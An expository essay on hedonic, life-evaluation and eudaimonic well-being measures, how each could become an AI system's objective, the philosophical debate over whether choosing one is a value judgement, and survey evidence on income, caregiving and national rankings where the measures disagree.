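# Pleasant feeling, life evaluation and flourishing as targets for AI: how the choice of a well-being measure carries values

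## Three kinds of well-being measure, and how one becomes an AI objective

A well-being measure is a set of questions about how a person's life is going, together with a rule for turning the answers into a number. Psychologists and economists built these measures to study people, and governments now use them too. By 2023, close to 90% of the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). A newer idea is to make such a number the goal of an AI system. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, argue that well-being should be a key objective in AI design, but they concede that nobody can observe it directly. A system that aims at well-being therefore has to rely on some measure of it, and the available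 measures assess different things.

Researchers call what a measure is meant to capture its construct. The OECD distinguishes three constructs of well-being: affect, a person's feelings at a particular time; life evaluation, a person's considered judgement of their own life; and eudaimonia, roughly the sense that one is living well, with purpose, competence and growth. Measures of affect are also called hedonic measures. The differences are easiest to see in the questions respondents are asked.

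### How people feel

The simplest hedonic measure is a checklist. In the version that the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends, respondents rate how much of the time yesterday they felt happy, worried, calm, sad, angry, joyful, tired and stressed, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). They also rate whether they smiled or laughed a lot. A statistics office then subtracts the average of the five unpleasant items from the average of the four pleasant ones to get an "affect balance" between −10 and +10.

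The Gallup World Poll, a yearly survey of about 1,000 people in each of more than a hundred countries, has a cruder yes-or-no version. Interviewers ask whether people felt enjoyment, worry, sadness, stress or anger during a lot of the previous day. They also ask whether people were treated with respect, and whether they learned or did something interesting. *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries* averages these last two answers with enjoyment into one positive score, although neither is strictly about a feeling.

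Checklists depend on memory, and Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, objected that yes-or-no answers about the past may or may not reflect what people felt. Killingsworth instead used over a million reports made in real time, a method known as experience sampling, which he had explained on Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2014). People sign up online, receive a text message a couple of times a day, and report their experience at the instant before it arrived. One of the questions is "How do you feel right now?" Researchers vary the format. In *The reciprocal effects of physical activity and happiness in adolescents*, participants moved a finger along a line from 0 to 100 at random moments to show how happy they were.

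Interrupting people all day burdens them, so the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the economist Alan Krueger and three co-authors devised a compromise, a questionnaire published in *The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM)* (2004). Respondents first write a private diary of the previous day as a series of scenes, most of them between fifteen minutes and two hours long. They open the envelope with the questions only after finishing the diary, so that the questions cannot influence what they write in it. For each scene, they record when it began and ended, what they were doing, where, and with whom, and they rate twelve feelings, including "warm/friendly" and "impatient for it to end", from 0 to 6.

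Because the scenes have start and end times, researchers can weight each feeling by how long it lasted. A two-hour commute then counts eight times as much as a fifteen-minute call with a friend. This rule is reasonable, but it reflects a choice to count every minute equally, whatever the person is doing.

### How people judge their lives

Life evaluation measures how people judge their lives as a whole, rather than how they felt on particular days. Its best-known question is the Cantril ladder, which the World Happiness Report uses to rank countries. Respondents picture a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and they say which step they are on. The question doesn't use the words "happiness" or "satisfaction", and respondents decide for themselves what the best and worst lives would be, so a farmer and a banker can both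 answer 7 with quite different lives in mind.

The *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024) has five statements, among them "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7 and add up the ratings for a total between 5 and 35. A total of 20 is neutral, and 31 or more means "extremely satisfied".

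Statistics offices with room for only one survey question on well-being use the one the OECD recommends for this case: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" In its notes for interviewers, the OECD explains that the question asks respondents for a considered judgement, not a report of their mood.

### Whether a life has certain qualities

Eudaimonic measures are based on a theory of what makes a life good and are used to assess whether the respondent's life has those things. The psychologist Carol Ryff, in *Psychological Well-Being Scales*, lists six of them: autonomy, environmental mastery (roughly, managing one's surroundings well), personal growth, positive relations with others, purpose in life and self-acceptance. A typical item, from SPARQtools' *Psychological Well Being 42 items* (2022), is "For me, life has been a continuous process of learning, changing,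 and growth." Respondents pick one of seven answers, from strongly agree to strongly disagree.

Tyler VanderWeele (2017), in *On the promotion of human flourishing*, argued that too many studies look only at a narrow outcome such as income, a single disease or pleasant feeling. He proposed measuring flourishing, a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. His index, which the Human Flourishing Program's *Our Flourishing Measures* prints in full, has two questions in each of five domains: how happy and satisfied people are, their health (physical and mental), their sense of meaning, their character, and their close relationships. A longer version adds two questions on financial and material stability. One of the character items is "I am always able to give up some happiness now for greater happiness later." A person who does this scores high on that item, but may well report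 worse feelings on a checklist about the previous day.

The index also includes items that are not eudaimonic. The first is the OECD's life-satisfaction question, word for word, and the second is about how happy the respondent usually feels. Averaging the domains into one score, which the Human Flourishing Program itself calls a "crude assessment", therefore mixes all three constructs.

Labels are used loosely elsewhere too, so it is safer to classify a measure by its question than by its name. *The reciprocal effects of physical activity and happiness in adolescents* applies the word "eudaemonic" to the question "Overall, how do you usually feel?", which participants answered by choosing from faces ranging from very happy to very unhappy. On any ordinary reading, this is a hedonic measure.

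### Value-laden measures and WEIRD samples

A measure is value-laden when treating a higher score as better requires a judgment about what is good for people. Another item on the 42-item form gives a higher score to people who voice opinions that most people oppose. Someone who prefers to keep the peace will score lower, and survey data cannot settle whether her life is worse as a result.

Hedonic measures also carry values. Of the four pleasant items in the OECD checklist, the OECD classes three (happy, joyful, smiling or laughing) as high in arousal, meaning energetic. Only "calm" is a quiet feeling, so the average gives energetic pleasures three times the weight of quiet ones. In philosophy, well-being involves values almost by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains the term as what is ultimately good for a person and classes it as a kind of value.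 If that is right, choosing a measure of well-being is partly a moral judgement.

It also matters whose answers the researchers studied. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan used the label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the societies that behavioural scientists sampled when making claims about people in general. Societies can be WEIRD to different degrees, and *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* scores countries on individualism, education, technological advancement, GDP per capita and democracy. The early results that Kahneman and colleagues cite for their diary method came from employed women in Texas.

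### From a questionnaire to an objective

An objective is the quantity that developers train an AI system to increase, or select or grade it for increasing. A well-being measure can become an objective in three ways.

Developers can put a well-being measure into a reward. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a number called a reward for how they turned out, and shifts towards the actions that earned high rewards. For example, a video app could ask a sample of users how they feel after watching and add their answers to a reward that previously counted only minutes watched. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose a mixed reward of this sort, though they do not think their measure is ready to be used as a reward without supervision.

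This route has a timing problem. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that well-being changes slowly, while AI systems go through optimisation cycles quickly. A developer who needs feedback by tomorrow will find momentary feelings much more convenient than life evaluations, which may take months to change. The training schedule could then determine which kind of well-being the system optimises for, without anyone having argued for that choice.

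Developers and outside researchers can also turn a measure into a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule for comparing models. The measure's components become the scoring categories. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Ruan and colleagues describe, scores a model's responses on seven dimensions, including relationships, meaning and faith. The scores measure how well a response fits somebody's account of a good life, without anyone reporting on their own life. The benchmark becomes an objective once developers use its scores to choose between versions of a model.

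In the remaining route, researchers fit a model that predicts people's survey answers from other facts about them, then use its predictions where answers are missing. The World Happiness Report includes a simple statistical version, in which six variables account for more than three quarters of the variation in average life evaluations across countries and years: income per head, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom to make life choices, generosity and freedom from corruption. An AI model could make similar predictions for individuals, for instance from what they write, and developers could then reward another system for raising the predicted score.

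A model can predict well-being without showing how to improve it. The World Happiness Report warns that its six factors show correlations and not clean causes, and that health and happiness, for example, each affect the other. A system that raises a predicted score may therefore only be raising things that used to go along with good lives. The prediction is also limited to what the survey measured, so a model fitted to ladder answers may be a poor guide to how much people worried yesterday.

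### One formula and four choices

Whichever route developers take, they have to get from many answers to one number. The usual way is a weighted sum:

F = Σᵢ aᵢ × (Σₖ wₖ × mᵢₖ)

The sign Σ means "add up". Inside the brackets, mᵢₖ is the score of person i on measure k, and wₖ is the weight of that measure. Adding up the weighted scores gives one number per person. The weight aᵢ says how much person i counts, and adding up over people gives F, the quantity that the system tries to increase. (In a benchmark, mᵢₖ is the mark for a response to a person's question, and not that person's own report.)

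Whoever defines F chooses which measures and which people to include, and how much weight to give each measure and each person.

The way a developer scales the scores affects how much each measure counts, even before any weights are set. The scores need a common scale because the ladder runs from 0 to 10, another questionnaire from 5 to 35 and a phone slider from 0 to 100. If a developer adds raw ladder and slider scores, moving a tenth of the way along the slider counts as much as moving up the whole ladder. The Flourishing AI Benchmark multiplies scores instead, using a geometric mean so that a strong score in one domain cannot hide a weak one in another. This still involves the same four choices, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is an average of the scores' logarithms.

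Using a single question does not avoid them either. The World Happiness Report defends its reliance on the ladder on the grounds that an index's variables and weights reflect the interests of the team that prepares it, whereas the ladder lets respondents judge what matters. The point about indexes is fair, and letting respondents judge is an advantage. But in the formula, a ladder-only ranking gives the ladder a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. Respondents did not choose those weights, since nobody asked them whether the ranking should count only their evaluation of their lives and ignore how they felt yesterday.

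An invented respondent makes this concrete. Maya looks after her father, who is ill. She answers the four questions that the UK's Office for National Statistics uses, all on a scale from 0 to 10, which *Informal caregiving, time use and experienced wellbeing* sets out. She gives 8 for satisfaction with her life, 9 for how worthwhile the things she does are, 4 for how happy she felt yesterday and 7 for how anxious she felt. Anxiety counts against her, so the analyst flips the 7 into a 3. The average of her two answers about feelings is 3.5. Her score, the part of the formula inside the brackets, now depends on the weights:

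| What counts | Maya's score |
|---|---|
| Feelings only | 3.5 |
| Life evaluation only | 8.0 |
| Eudaimonic answer only | 9.0 |
| The three constructs equally | 6.8 |
| The four questions equally | 6.0 |

The last two rows both look like neutral averages. They differ because two of the four questions are about feelings, so counting by question gives feelings half the total weight instead of a third.

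Suppose an AI assistant could arrange a paid carer for several evenings a week. Maya's feelings would improve by 2 points, her sense that what she does is worthwhile would fall by 1, and her life satisfaction would not change. With equal weights on the three constructs, her score rises by a third of a point and the assistant books the carer. With the same answers but weights of 0.2 on feelings, 0.3 on life evaluation and 0.5 on the eudaimonic answer, her score falls by 0.1 and the assistant does not book the carer.

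The weights on people work the same way. Say there is only one carer, and the same evenings would raise the score of another respondent, Tom, by 0.2. With equal weights, the carer goes to Maya, whose gain is 0.33. But if the designers count Tom double, perhaps because he is worse off to begin with, his gain becomes 0.4 and the carer goes to him. A neighbour who never received the survey has no scores in the formula, so sending her the carer would not raise F.

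## Why choosing a measure is a moral judgement

Whether Maya gets a carer depends on how much weight the designers give to her feelings, her judgement of her life and her sense that what she does is worthwhile. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova argues in five steps that researchers cannot discover which of these is her well-being in the way chemists discovered what water is made of, because they must first make a value judgement.

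1. Some scientific claims link a plain fact to something that researchers cannot define without a view of what is good. One of her examples is "Living in East Saint Louis harms health". Where people live is a matter of record, but any definition of health includes a view of what it is to be in good condition. She calls such claims mixed.
2. Well-being is a variable of this kind. Researchers who define it as pleasant feeling, as satisfaction or as good functioning are choosing between views of what it is for a life to go well.
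3. They make this choice even if they never think about it. A psychologist who hands out the usual life-satisfaction questionnaire, because everyone in her field does, takes over a judgement from the people who founded the field.
4. The choice limits what she can discover. With a life-satisfaction questionnaire, she will never find someone who complains constantly about a life that is in fact going well. With a purely hedonic measure, she will never find a tortured artist who is doing well, however firmly the artist endorses his life.
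5. So any finding that something raises well-being depends on the data and also on an earlier judgement of value.

Choosing a well-being measure involves what philosophers call prudential values, which concern what is good for the person living the life. The choice becomes a moral one when somebody, such as a government or an AI developer, acts on it on behalf of other people.

Values also affect science in more familiar ways, such as when researchers decide which topics deserve study or how much evidence they need before calling a drug dangerous. Alexandrova thinks mixed claims are a separate case. Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, disagrees. He thinks a team that defines well-being as life satisfaction has simply picked life satisfaction as its topic. He may be right, but the fifth step holds either way, since it doesn't require the judgement to be of a new kind.

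### One finding, three claims

Alexandrova takes another example from the psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues, who reported that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. The table restates this finding in terms of each construct. For each restatement, it also gives the premise needed to turn it back into a claim about well-being and the philosophical theories that would support that premise.

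| Construct | What a survey could show about people with long commutes | Premise needed | Supporting theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic | They feel worse | A life goes well if it feels good | Hedonism |
| Life evaluation | They rate their lives lower | A life goes well if the person judges that it does, or gets what she wants | Judgement theories, desire theories |
| Eudaimonic | They report less purpose, competence or closeness to others | A life goes well if it contains certain goods, or develops human capacities | Objective-list theories, perfectionism |

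Any of the three survey results could be true without the others. Someone who moves to a village for the garden and the school may hate the train, see less of her friends and still rate her life higher than before. No survey of commuters, however large, could provide the premises in the third column.

The definition of well-being sometimes determines what a claim about it can mean. The psychologist Gruber and two colleagues argued in 2011 that happiness is not always good for people, because it can harm problem solving, social bonds and mental health. If well-being is just happiness, their claim can only mean that some happiness leads to a greater loss of happiness later.

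### How well the theories fit the measures

Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020), in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, accept that constructs and philosophical theories can be matched to some extent. But the match is loose in every row of the table.

Hedonism concerns all the pleasures and pains in a life, while the OECD checklist covers nine items on a single day. A hedonist could accept this as a sample, but would want to know why the list includes anger and not boredom.

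Life evaluation fits desire theories badly. On a desire theory, people do well when they actually get what they want. A man whose wife is secretly planning to leave him may report a very satisfying life, although he is not getting the marriage he wants. Economists who think of well-being as getting what one prefers have usually measured income and consumption instead. Judgement theories fit the ladder much better, but Mitchell and Alexandrova note that most philosophers do not favour life satisfaction as a definition of well-being, so the measure that governments use most has rather little philosophical support.

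Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. The philosopher Guy Fletcher's list includes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. But eudaimonic questionnaires record whether respondents think they have such things, so a bully who believes he is kind gets the top score for character. The lists also differ, since Ryff's six qualities include neither virtue nor pleasure. Her items on personal growth would be easier to justify than those on self-acceptance under perfectionism, the view that a good life develops human capacities.

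A researcher can use a measure without believing the theory beside it in the table. Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, borrow the term "marker" for anything that is part of well-being, produces it or reliably indicates it. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself might still track people's moods, because people with friends tend to be more cheerful. This is sensible in a survey but riskier as an AI system's objective, because the system may find ways to cheer people up that leave them without friends.

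Alexandrova blames philosophers for much of the mismatch. In an interview excerpted in Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, she says the main theories are "pretty much unusable in practice" because they are so abstract and philosophers don't see turning them into measures as their job.

### The case for several constructs

Mitchell and Alexandrova conclude that the science of well-being should keep its variety of constructs, a position known as construct pluralism.

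There are two reasons to keep more than one measure of well-being. The first is that people need different constructs for different purposes. A palliative care nurse and an urban planner both care about well-being, but the nurse would learn nothing useful about a dying patient from the planner's questions on access to parks and sports facilities. The second is uncertainty about which questionnaire is best. Researchers judge questionnaires by several standards, such as whether the items cover the relevant aspects of well-being and whether scores correlate with the things they should. A questionnaire can do well on one standard and badly on another, and there is no agreed rule for trading them off. If researchers kept only one questionnaire, they would have no others to check it against.

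Their worry is that this is happening anyway, with life satisfaction as the winner. They put its success down mostly to convenience. One question fits into any large survey, the answers are easy to compare across studies, and the result is a single number. Happiness economists need such a number for their standard equation:

Wᵢₜ = α + βxᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Wᵢₜ is the well-being that person i reports at time t, and xᵢₜ stands for circumstances such as income. The coefficient β measures how much those circumstances matter, α is a constant, and εᵢₜ covers measurement error and unobserved factors. The equation takes only one measure of well-being, and economists nearly always use life satisfaction. They have used this approach to weigh the costs and benefits of ending the UK's Covid-19 lockdown. Mitchell and Alexandrova grant that convenience is an advantage and that a science of life satisfaction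 is better than none, but they call a science limited to life satisfaction "hopelessly impoverished".

The argument is persuasive for research, where nurses and planners can use different measures. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI assistant, which may serve both of them as well as the patient. A commenter on the Daily Nous post raised a similar problem, asking what to do when two definitions of well-being lead to different recommendations. The fullest answer in the thread was that this is a new context that needs its own broader construct, which would have to be justified on political and pragmatic grounds. That seems right, but it implies that pluralism does not determine which weights a developer should use.

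### Leaving the measure neutral

Some psychologists deny making value judgements. *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science* (Alexandrova, 2017) quotes Martin Seligman, a founder of positive psychology, telling the *New York Times* that his field "describes rather than prescribes". On this view, "well-being" in a study is just a name for whatever the questionnaire measures.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel developed a careful version of this idea in 1961. He distinguished appraising something, which means endorsing an ideal and judging whether the thing meets it, from estimating how far it has the features an ideal calls for. A doctor can estimate how closely a patient matches the textbook description of anaemia without any view on whether anaemia is bad. Gruber's claim can be made conditional in the same way: if well-being is good functioning over a whole life, then happiness can impede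 well-being. A reader can accept this conditional while rejecting that definition of well-being.

Alexandrova objects that researchers still have to decide which "ifs" to investigate. They could study all three constructs, but it is hard to see why they should stop there, when other traditions have understood well-being as knowledge of God or as a meditative state. Nobody can study every view, and leaving some out involves judging them less plausible. She also doubts that philosophers could settle the values in advance, because value questions keep coming up during research. For example, someone who studies children has to decide what counts as healthy parental involvement.

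Peters answers some of this well. A researcher may pick a definition simply because nobody has studied it yet. He also notes that the "if" helps with two dangers that Alexandrova herself describes. One is imposition, where researchers build in a view of the good life that the people they study have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, where researchers fail to notice that they have done so. She reports, for example, that a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means!" An explicit "if" makes the assumption hard to miss and doesn't commit anyone to it.

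Peters seems to be right that researchers can stay neutral when they publish findings, because they can state them conditionally. An AI's objective cannot leave the condition open. The statement "if well-being is life satisfaction, the carer does nothing for Maya" is neutral, but an assistant that does not book the carer for that reason acts as though well-being is life satisfaction. Peters leaves such decisions to moral philosophers and democratic decision-makers, so his view also requires someone to make them.

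### Letting statistics decide

Psychologists test their questionnaires by construct validation. They start from a theory of what they want to measure, predict what the scores should and should not correlate with, and check those predictions. The Satisfaction with Life Scale is a typical success. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) recount in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* that a single underlying factor accounted for 66% of the variation in answers, which suggests that the scale's five statements measure one thing. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores also correlated at 0.43 with ratings from a long interview (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one).

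The interviewers rated how active people remained and how inclined they were towards self-directed learning. A low rating for a contented man who liked to sit in his garden would have counted as evidence against the scale. Even the check, then, seems to assume that a good old age involves activity and learning.

Lange and Grünbaum ask whether validation could ever show that one theory of well-being is better than another. In their invented example, psychologists build a scale on the perfectionist idea that students do well when they develop their talents and powers of reflection. The theory predicts that high scorers will spend more time with friends and have fewer mental health problems, but in the data they spend less time with friends and are just as prone to depression. The predictions based on a rival, hedonist scale turn out to be correct. By the logic of validation, this is evidence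 that students' well-being consists in pleasant feeling.

Many moral philosophers would reject that inference. They think we should work out what well-being is through argument, using thought experiments and counterexamples, and that no pattern of correlations could show that developing your talents is not good for you. Validation can't persuade them, because it works only if the theory can be revised in response to data. Lange and Grünbaum see a dilemma here, because people who let survey data revise their theory of well-being risk neglecting its evaluative side, while people who refuse have no scientific way to show that any scale measures well-being.

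Alexandrova and Haybron object that even with trustworthy data, two quite different measures can both pass validation. Some researchers have preferred life evaluation to measures of feeling because it correlates more strongly with things like income and good government. But a stronger correlation with income does not necessarily make a measure better. If hedonism is true, feeling may correlate less with income simply because money matters less to well-being than policymakers suppose.

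Their other example is PANAS, a popular questionnaire with twenty items about mood. Its designers began with a long list of English mood words and cut it down statistically. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but leaves out joy, sadness and stress, which anyone starting from a theory of happiness would have included.

Validation can identify a scale whose items do not belong together, or one that gives implausible results, but it cannot determine which of the remaining scales measures what matters. Alexandrova and Haybron therefore propose a further test, "normative validity", based on whether a measure reflects what is important about its construct. They think that, at the very least, it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being makes its construct important. This is a reasonable test, but applying it still requires value judgements.

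### Asking people themselves

Defenders of life satisfaction call it the most democratic measure because it lets respondents supply the values instead of having researchers impose theirs. Mitchell and Alexandrova reply that it is democratic only in a "very limited sense". Nobody discusses with respondents what well-being means to them, and respondents cannot reject the idea that a life is something to be satisfied with, as one might be with a product.

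Researchers could go further and ask a community to define well-being. Alexandrova objects that people within a community disagree, and that any rule for resolving their disagreement is itself a value judgement. Peters answers that researchers could keep their own values out by adopting the majority's definition or reporting how many people hold each one. This does keep their values out of the content of the definition, but adopting the majority's view still needs a defence, particularly to the minority, whose lives will also be judged by the resulting number.

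Alexandrova still favours consultation. Between 2010 and 2012, the UK's Office for National Statistics published a draft set of domains of well-being and asked the public whether the set was complete and whether the balance between objective and subjective measures was right. The final measure combined happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning with objective indicators such as life expectancy. She would like more demanding exercises, in which scholars, the people who collect the data, policymakers and a representative sample of those affected deliberate together. She admits that these would be expensive and might not work.

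Consultation of this kind makes the science more legitimate because it replaces the researchers' private judgement with one that more people have had a chance to contest. *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a post on The Brains Blog, similarly argues that the science's legitimacy depends on making the value judgements openly and including the people they affect, not on getting well-being "right".

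### Value-laden, arbitrary and biased

Choosing a well-being measure involves values, but this does not by itself make the research arbitrary, biased or merely a matter of opinion. A measure is arbitrary if nobody has a relevant reason for choosing it over the alternatives. Research is biased if the researchers' values distort what they find once they have settled on a definition.

Segregation research shows how a concept can be value-laden without biasing the results. *Thick Concepts and Impartiality* (Risjord, Khalifa and Millson, 2025) discusses hypersegregation, a concept the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton introduced in 1989. A minority group is hypersegregated in a city if it scores at least 0.6 on four of five indices of segregation. Massey and Denton chose this definition partly because these forms of segregation do extra harm when they occur together, which is a value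 judgement. But people with opposite politics would get the same results if they applied the definition to the same data. Later researchers applied it to the 2000 US census and found that Black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas, Hispanic residents in two, and Asian and Native American residents in none.

*Thick Concepts and Impartiality* concludes that researchers can and should test mixed claims impartially, while *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* defends a disciplined role for values in supporting the ethical side of such claims. Measuring well-being also differs from measuring segregation, because census officials count residents without any theory of segregation, whereas the items in a well-being questionnaire usually come from somebody's idea of a good life. Values can therefore enter with each new item, even after researchers think they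 have settled the definition. Once the items are fixed, however, the findings may still contradict what the researchers hoped, for example by showing that commuters are happy.

Value judgements need not be arbitrary, because people can give reasons for them, including factual ones. Developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans who grow up in institutions. A developer who picks life satisfaction because it was already in the dataset has made a more arbitrary choice than one who picks a contestable list of virtues and gives reasons for it.

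Sometimes nobody needs to choose a measure. Alexandrova advises researchers to check whether a finding holds under every plausible construct before arguing about which is correct. If an evening carer had improved Maya's feelings, her life satisfaction and her sense that what she does is worthwhile, the assistant would have booked one under any set of positive weights. How much the choice matters therefore depends partly on how often the three measures disagree, which is an empirical question.

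## Where the three measures disagree

Income is the best-known case in which the choice of measure seemed to change the answer. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses from 2008 and 2009, when Gallup surveyed 1,000 US residents a day. Respondents placed themselves on the ladder and answered yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Kahneman and Deaton averaged happiness, enjoyment and frequent smiling or laughter into a score for positive feelings, averaged worry and sadness into one for "blue affect", and analysed stress separately.

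Kahneman and Deaton then plotted each score against the logarithm of household income, so that every doubling of income counts as an equal step. Ladder scores rose with income across the whole range. People with more than $120,000 a year scored 0.23 of a rung higher than those with $90,000 to $120,000. In positive feelings, the same two groups differed by about a third of a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. Kahneman and Deaton inferred that feelings stop improving at around $75,000, and concluded that high income "buys life satisfaction but not happiness".

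### What became of the $75,000 plateau

Killingsworth did not find the plateau in his real-time data, which consisted of 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed adults in the United States. They rated their feelings on a sliding scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Feelings rose with the logarithm of income at practically the same rate below $80,000 (a slope of 0.109) as above it (0.110). The sample was not representative, though participants' incomes closely matched the US census.

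He suspected that the plateau some studies found came from their answer options. In those studies, over 70% of the answers from the poorest respondents were already at the highest possible level of positive feeling. Richer people may have felt better still, but they couldn't report that on a yes-or-no question. On the slider, only 5.5% of answers were at the top.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the slider data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Earlier analyses had compared the average feelings of each income group. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) instead compared unhappier people across income groups, and did the same for happier people. Among the least happy 15%, feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among people in the middle, feelings kept improving steadily, and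 among the happiest 30% they improved faster above $100,000 than below it.

Both sides had found something real. The three researchers compare the yes-or-no questions from 2010 to a test of mental functioning that nearly all healthy people pass. Such a test can detect dementia but can't rank people who don't have it. The 2010 questions likewise detected unhappiness, which does stop falling at higher incomes, perhaps because the remaining miseries are ones like bereavement and depression.

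The contrast Kahneman and Deaton found between life evaluation and feelings was much smaller when Killingsworth measured both with sliders. Kahneman and Deaton had measured life evaluation on a ladder with eleven possible answers and feelings with questions that had two. In Killingsworth's data, both rose with income, though income correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (0.17) than with feelings (0.09). Both correlations are small. Median happiness was only about five points out of 100 higher at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

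Other studies are divided. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* reviews work on American and German surveys that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. But *Economic development and emotional well-being* finds that, across 33 European countries, higher GDP goes with both better feelings and higher life satisfaction when people can report their feelings on graded scales. On balance, income seems to be tied more closely to how people judge their lives than to how they feel, but the old claim that income stops mattering for feelings was too strong.

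A developer who has chosen to measure feelings could therefore still get either result, depending on whether users tap a button or move a slider. The result also depends on how much weight each person gets. If these patterns reflect what money does for people, a developer who counts only the unhappiest would see almost no value in incomes above $100,000, while one who counts everyone equally would see some.

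### Weekends, degrees and chores

Some other circumstances separate the measures more sharply than income does. Kahneman and Deaton expressed each circumstance's link with well-being as a multiple of the link for high income, which in their data meant roughly a fourfold difference in earnings. For a college degree, the multiple was 0.48 on the ladder but only 0.03 for positive feelings. For weekends, it was 0.01 on the ladder and 1.13 for positive feelings. If these links are causal, grading an assistant on ladder answers would favor steering people towards a degree, while grading it on feelings would favor protecting their weekends.

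People who look after an elderly or disabled relative or friend, as Maya does, reported more worry and sadness, and the increase was about as large as the reduction from high income. On the ladder, caregiving was linked to a loss only a quarter the size of the gain from high income. Headaches had a much larger link with feelings than with the ladder, though the comparison is a little unfair, because Gallup's questions about headaches and feelings covered the same day, while the ladder question covered life in general.

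Purpose and feelings can also diverge. *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) cites evidence that paying others to do unwanted chores makes people happier but does not necessarily give their lives more meaning. Much of what people want from an AI assistant is help with unwanted chores.

### The same countries in different orders

The most recent World Happiness Report ranks 147 countries by their average position on the ladder from 2023 to 2025. Finland comes first with 7.8, followed by Iceland, Denmark and Costa Rica, and Afghanistan comes last with 1.4. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) present the ranking in their chapter *International evidence on happiness and social media*. They prefer the ladder to questions about feelings because its answers are more stable, differ more between countries and depend more on people's circumstances. Alexandrova and Haybron's objection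 about income applies to the third reason.

Gallup's Positive Experience Index ranks countries by feelings. According to Gallup's *Emotional Wellbeing* (2026), it is the average percentage of yes answers to five questions about the previous day, on enjoyment, laughter, rest, learning and being treated with respect. The World Economic Forum's *These are the world’s most positive countries* (2019) describes an edition in which Paraguay came first with 85 and Indonesia was the only country in the top ten outside Latin America. Newsroom Panama's *Gallup Survey* covers a later edition, in which Paraguay and Panama shared first place with 86, against a world average of 71. But on the ladder, Panama is now 39th and Paraguay 57th.

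Answers to single questions are more revealing than the index. Gallup's *Global Emotions 2025* (2025) gives the five highest and five lowest of 144 countries on each question. Denmark comes first for enjoyment, at 93%, so a country can do well on both feelings and the ladder. But Senegal is second for smiling and laughing and 107th on the ladder. Kazakhstan has the smallest share of people who worry, yet it is also among the five countries where the fewest people smile or laugh a lot. Judging whether Kazakhs feel good therefore requires deciding how to weigh laughter against worry.

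The third construct ranks nations in yet another order. Oishi and Diener (2014), in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, used Gallup data from 132 nations and found that life satisfaction was much higher in rich nations, but meaning in life was higher in poor ones. Religion seems to be part of the reason, and it remained important after they accounted for education, fertility and individualism. Today quotes the question as "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" People can only answer yes or no, so it has the same weakness as the 2010 questions about feelings. It can show that more people in poor nations find some meaning in their lives, but not how much.

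VanderWeele's flourishing index, which mixes the constructs, avoids this problem by using scales from 0 to 10. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on it for 22 countries. The table compares some of these countries' flourishing scores with their ladder scores and their answers on enjoyment. The flourishing scores leave out the two questions on financial stability, and the ranks in brackets are among the 22 countries only.

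| Country | Ladder, 2023–2025 | Felt enjoyment yesterday, 2024 | Flourishing index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7.3 (1st) | 41–88% | 7.0 (18th) |
| Mexico | 7.0 (3rd) | 90% | 8.2 (2nd) |
| United States | 6.8 (6th) | 41–88% | 7.2 (15th) |
| Japan | 6.1 (13th) | 41–88% | 5.9 (22nd) |
| Indonesia | 5.6 (14th) | 91% | 8.5 (1st) |
| Türkiye | 5.3 (16th) | 40% | 6.6 (21st) |
| Nigeria | 4.8 (18th) | 41–88% | 7.8 (5th) |

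(Gallup gives exact figures for enjoyment only at the two ends of its list. Every other country lies between 41% and 88%.)

Mexico ranks high on every measure and Türkiye ranks low, but Sweden, Indonesia and Nigeria rank very differently depending on the measure. Across all 22 countries, the ladder and flourishing rankings are practically unrelated. Their rank correlation, calculated from the published averages, is −0.09, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Adding the questions about money back into the flourishing index raises it only to 0.02.

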